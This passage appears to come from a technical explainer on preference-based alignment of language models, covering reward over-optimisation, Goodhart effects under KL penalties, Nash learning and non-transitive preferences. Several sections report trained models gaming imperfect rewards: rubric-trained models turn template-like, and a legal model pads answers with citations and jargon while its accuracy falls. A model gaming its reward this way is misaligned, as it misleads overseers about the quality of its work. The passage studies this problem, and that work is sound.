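| 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.83 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 6.89 | 7.99 | 0.003 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises and then collapses while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. At β = 1, the proxy reward has risen by 4.08 and the average overestimate by 4.12, so the true reward has fallen. Mroueh proves more generally that the true reward gains less when the proxy overestimates it.

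The reward model would have looked excellent before training, because its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true rewards over the reference's responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reward ranks two common outputs correctly but gives the worst output the highest score. The baseline produces that worst output 2% of the time, and optimisation then makes it more likely.

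The correlation does predict the start of the curve. For small KL divergences K from the reference, the optimum for the proxy increases the true reward by approximately

ρ × s_r × √(2K),

where ρ is the correlation under the reference and s_r is the standard deviation of the true reward. To see this, write t for 1/β and use the fact that the optimum weights each response by e^(t r̂(y)). For small t, the gain in true reward is t times the covariance of the true and proxy rewards, and K is t²/2 times the variance of the proxy. Eliminating t gives the formula. At β = 4 it predicts a gain of 0.17, and the actual gain is 0.16. It says nothing about the later collapse, which depends on responses that are rare under the reference.

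Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such rare errors are large enough to make the reward error *heavy-tailed*, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true value than the reference policy, despite the KL penalty. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. Moving 0.1% of the probability to responses with an error above a million raises the proxy reward by about 1,000 but adds only about 0.02 to the KL divergence. People comparing the two policies' answers would notice almost no difference. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which they prove that weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. The heavy-tailed result therefore describes a possible problem with future rewards more than a cause of current failures.

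### Over-optimisation in trained models

Experiments with language models have found the same rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known result, from Gao and colleagues in 2023. As the allowed KL divergence increases, the true reward at first follows the square-root curve, but past some point it falls. The paper examines how that point depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, since more data should let a developer move further from the reference.

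In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the process while training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, called a rubric. An inexpensive language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their weighted share of the total. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every 20 steps, the inexpensive judge and a stronger one graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

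For the largest model on the medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Some of the decline on the medical questions may be noise, since the peak is the best of about 30 measurements, but noise is unlikely to explain the fall of more than 20 points on the science questions.

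The stronger judge could also be wrong. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift that judge's whole curve, not make it fall while the other curve rose. They acknowledge that this does not rule out errors that change as the policy changes. To support their reading, they examined the answers and found increasingly uniform, template-like text.

Their remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. For the largest model, this raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. It reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it, since the science scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks. The reward was a rubric score rather than a model fitted to comparisons, so the experiment is evidence about imperfect rewards in general.

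*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a sharper failure in a legal reasoning model, also trained with GRPO. The questions had known answers, so measuring quality did not depend on a judge's taste. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, a loss of 43 percentage points in accuracy. The proxy reward rose, and the answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

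Accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, when the logged KL divergence was at most 0.007. If 0.007 were the divergence for whole responses to the test questions, the total variation bound would limit the difference in accuracy from the starting model to about 6 points. The logged values are more likely to be averages per token, or the test may have used different prompts or decoding from training, so the drop may not have happened very close to the starting model. A KL divergence is hard to use as a safety limit unless the report states what it was averaged over.

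DPO over-optimises too. Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the initial models on AlpacaEval 2. For every initial model, the win rate rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest validation loss selected a worse checkpoint than stopping at the highest win rate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation that begins before the first epoch ends.

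These results do not mean that every imperfect reward eventually makes a model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so optimising the reward does no harm. The true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on where the errors are.

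A small gap also does not show whether developers can prevent over-optimisation without new data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025), which introduced χ²PO, distinguishes two possible causes of over-optimisation. The comparisons may contain too little information about the responses that the trained policy will give, in which case no algorithm can help. Or the algorithm may rely on its reward estimates where the data are thin. The paper argues that the second cause is important, since χ²PO can work with weaker coverage. But a cautious algorithm can only keep a policy close to responses the data cover, and developers still need new labels to find out whether an unfamiliar response is good.

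A developer can estimate before training how much human-rated quality will improve as a policy optimises a given proxy. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) makes this estimate from several human ratings of each response. The estimate applies only to small KL divergences, so it can't locate a peak in quality at a larger divergence. To find that peak, the developer has to measure win rates against a fixed opponent at regular checkpoints, using judges that played no part in training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

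## When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

S compares the learned policy with the optimum for a reward, and that reward exists only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. When they don't, a developer can still measure win probabilities but needs a different policy to compare the learned one with.

### How the model fails

The Bradley-Terry model requires odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. One person's choices can break this rule and even form a cycle. Suppose a reader picks the more accurate of two answers, or the shorter one if they are about equally accurate. Answer A is the most accurate and the longest, C is the least accurate and the shortest, and B is in between. The reader prefers B to A and C to B, since each is shorter and nearly as accurate, but prefers A to C because A is clearly more accurate.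 *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that cycles arise because different aspects of the same objects can prevail in different comparisons. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites two studies that observed such patterns in human preference data.

Language models, which often serve as judges, have the same problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, i must beat k at least as often as the higher of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of this rule that are too large to be sampling noise in every combination of model and dataset, even after controlling for effects such as the order of the options. A cycle in measured win rates may therefore come from the judge rather than from people's preferences.

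A population's pooled preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each member's preferences follow it. Suppose half of users have rewards (4, 2, 0) for A, B and C, and the other half have no preference. A then beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under the model, the odds multiply, so A should beat C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

Two groups of equal size cannot produce a cycle. A beats B overall exactly when the two groups' reward differences add up to more than zero, and these sums add along the chain from A to C. Groups of unequal size can:

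| Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A beats B with probability 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.354 = 0.543, and B beats C with the same probability. But A beats C with probability only 0.3 × 1.000 + 0.7 × 0.231 = 0.462, so the preferences form a cycle. The minority already prefers A to B and B to C almost every time, so doubling the reward difference barely strengthens its preference, but it clearly strengthens the majority's opposite preference. Three equally common users with different rankings can produce a stronger cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, each response beats the next one in the cycle with probability 2/3.

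### The missing target

A developer can still fit a Bradley-Terry reward to such data, but the result depends on which responses people compared. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward reproduces each response's probability of beating a random response from the policy that generated the data. It therefore ranks responses by that probability. The table gives these probabilities, in per cent, for the two-group population.

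| Source of both responses | A | B | C | Highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response equally often | 50.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 | A |
| Reference policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 49.4 | 51.3 | 49.5 | B |
| Learned policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 50.1 | 49.6 | 50.2 | C |

The users are the same in every row, yet each response comes first once. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes the same effect in a simple cyclic game, where the model gives the top rank to whichever player wins the most common pairing. The KL-regularised optimum for a fitted reward also changes with the data, so a developer who collects new comparisons from the trained policy changes that optimum.

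*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates this ranking to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. The Borda count can fail to pick a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other one head to head.

### What survives

Win probability and the total variation bound, including its sharpened form TV − TV²/2, still apply without the Bradley-Terry model because they require only that P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. The tanh factor no longer applies, since it was derived from a range of rewards.

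The bound √(KL/6) also survives, although the earlier derivation used Bradley-Terry noise. Take any policy μ and any set of responses to which it gives total probability s. When μ plays against itself, these responses win half of their comparisons with one another and at most all of the others. They therefore contribute at most s²/2 + s(1 − s) to μ's overall win probability. For a variable spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the top share s contributes exactly this amount to the average. The responses' chances of beating μ are therefore no more spread out than a uniform variable, which is all the earlier argument needed. For any two policies,

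|P(π ≻ μ) − 1/2| ≤ √(KL(π || μ)/6).

### The Nash policy

Without a reward, one can look for a policy that no rival beats. Munos and colleagues define it through a game in which two players each choose a policy and pay a KL penalty:

V_β(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π || π_ref) + β KL(π′ || π_ref).

The first player tries to raise V_β and the second to lower it. The game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Both players use the same policy there, the *Nash policy* π_N, which satisfies

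π_N(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_N)/β).

This is IPO's optimum with the policy itself as the opponent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls it by its game-theoretic name, a quantal response equilibrium.

For the two-group population, the Nash policy without a penalty is (0.346, 0.309, 0.346), and each response beats it exactly half the time. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture represents a divided population better than a reward optimum does. In one of their examples, a tiny shift in group sizes switches the unpenalised reward optimum from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash policy's probabilities barely change.

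The Nash policy differs from the target even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, for the same reason that IPO's optimum does. With the original rewards (2, 1, 0) and β = 0.2, the Nash policy is (0.543, 0.276, 0.181), close to the target for β = 1.

### The best-response lemma and the duality gap

Fix an opponent μ. Each response then has a fixed probability of winning, P(y ≻ μ), which acts as its reward. The best response to μ is

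BR(μ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β),

and the derivation of the reward identity carries over without change:

V_β(BR(μ), μ) − V_β(π, μ) = β KL(π || BR(μ)).

Zhang and colleagues state this as a lemma in their 2026 work on games. The loss from not playing a best response is thus a KL divergence, whatever form preferences take. Replacing P(y ≻ y′) in the game with its log-odds recovers the reward case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's reward only adds a constant. The best response to every opponent is then π*_β, and the lemma becomes the identity for the regularised reward gap. Ye, Xiong and colleagues point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) that this payoff splits the game into two separate reward problems.

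The *duality gap* measures how much the best opponent gains against a policy, counted once for each player's side of the game:

DualGap(π) = max V_β(π′, π) − min V_β(π, π′), with both taken over π′.

The two sides are mirror images, and V_β(π, π) = 1/2, so the lemma gives

DualGap(π) = 2β KL(π || BR(π)).

The duality gap is zero only at the Nash policy. In the original example with β = 0.2, the best response to the learned policy is (0.537, 0.286, 0.177). It gains 0.011, so the learned policy's duality gap is 0.022, compared with 0.134 for the reference policy.

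The duality gap also limits the win probability against the Nash policy. The best response to π_N is π_N itself, so against it π falls short by β KL(π || π_N). By symmetry, π_N gains that amount against π, and the best opponent gains at least as much. Hence β KL(π || π_N) is at most half the duality gap, and

|P(π_N ≻ π) − 1/2| ≤ √(DualGap(π)/(12β)).

In the example this limit is 0.096, and the true value is 0.053.

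A developer can estimate the gap without training an opponent, since it equals

2 [ β log E[exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)] + β KL(π || π_ref) − 1/2 ], with y from π_ref.

The first term resembles log Z, but a win probability lies between 0 and 1, so no two weights differ by more than a factor of e^(1/β). This limit is still large at β = 0.1, about 22,000.

Learning the Nash policy from a fixed dataset is harder than learning the target. Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap can shrink as 1/n, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this rate to sequences of decisions. But the data must cover the Nash policy paired with every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt that such coverage is realistic for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two models in the Gemma family,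 and recommend collecting fresh comparisons during training.

Weak fixed opponents make policies look alike, and using an adaptive opponent also avoids this problem. In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, an RLHF policy beat the starting model 99.0% of the time and a Nash-trained policy beat it 98.2% of the time, but the Nash-trained policy won 59.8% of the comparisons between the two. A language model judged the comparisons, and the two policies learned from different kinds of preference model, so the result does not establish which method is better.

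### Win rates and welfare

A policy that no opponent beats may still serve users poorly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how poorly. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y′))). The number b, which they write as β, sets how reliably users choose what they like better. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, as the number of comparisons grows without limit, between

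- the highest average utility of any policy within a given KL divergence of the reference, and
- the average utility of the policy the method returns.

A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

| Method | Without a KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about b for large b; at most of order b² | at least exponential in b; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
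| Nash learning | (b/2)(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)) | the same |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least the Nash value | at least the Nash value |

If a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, b is 4.6 and the Nash value is 2.34. The Nash policy then always achieves at least 43% of the best average utility.

The proof for Nash learning is short. Let U be average utility and let ℓ = (σ(b) − 1/2)/b. On the allowed range, a straight-line bound on the logistic function gives

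P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ b [U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π′)].

Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. π wins against π′ at least half of the time, so the left side is not negative, and U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), the value in the table. When training uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares π with policies no further from the reference than π is.

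No method can do better with one comparison per user, because very different populations can produce the same labels. Suppose b = 4.6 and 19% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The remaining users have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. Each response then wins about 50% of its comparisons against any other, so nothing in the labels identifies A as better, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of every other response is 0.08.

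The exponential result for RLHF uses a less typical case, in which almost all comparisons involve a popular response that the reference policy rarely gives. The fitted reward is therefore inaccurate for the two responses that the policy can realistically choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

These results limit what we can infer about welfare from a population's win rate. Suppose switching from one policy to another lowers utility by one unit for 27% of users and raises it by 0.35 for the rest. Average utility falls, but at b = 4.6 the new policy wins 61% of comparisons. The highest win rate possible without a rise in average utility is 62%. We find this bound by drawing a line from the point on the logistic curve at the largest possible loss, tangent to the rest of the curve. So at this b, a win rate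 between 38% and 62% does not determine which policy serves users better on average.

The distortion ratio depends on where utility is zero, and it assumes the same b for everyone, which treats consistent choices as strong preferences. In the two-group population, always answering A gives the highest average reward, 2.40, compared with 1.62 for the unpenalised Nash policy. That advantage comes entirely from the minority's much larger reward differences. If those users are simply more careful labellers, the case for A disappears. Averages can also hide how individual groups fare. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the Nash policy's welfare guarantee applies to the whole population but not to its subgroups.

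### The case for keeping the model

A Bradley-Terry reward gives each response one number, so it produces a single ranking and a target with an exact formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model also lets Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rank models without comparing every pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that preference models of this kind are easier for theorists to work with, but calls the transitivity they impose a decisive disadvantage.

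The Bradley-Terry model also fits some data well enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that preference models designed to capture cycles barely improve predictions of held-out Arena votes, although it also argues that Bradley-Terry odds fail for similar language models. In an earlier set of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the full set of models did not form a consistent order. Arena votes are pooled over many prompts and users, so they provide little evidence about cycles among responses to one prompt.

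Reward models provide a more direct test. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise model, which reads both responses together, from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and on the same data. On the RewardBench test set, their accuracies were within two percentage points of each other for chat and safety, but on reasoning the pairwise model scored 94.8% and the reward model 87.8%. The gap on reasoning may have more to do with how well each model generalises than with cycles in people's preferences. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the typical 70% accuracy of reward models is a sign that the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly, but this is weak evidence because people often disagree about which response is better.

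A developer can test the Bradley-Terry model by collecting labels for all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. If the model holds, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the population where half of users have no preference, the sum is 1.60, but the log-odds of A over C are 1.05. With about 190 comparisons per pair, that difference would be two standard errors. The cycle in the 30–70 population is much weaker, and separating each win rate from one half would take about 700 comparisons per pair. A developer would need to repeat the test on many prompts to learn how common such failures are.
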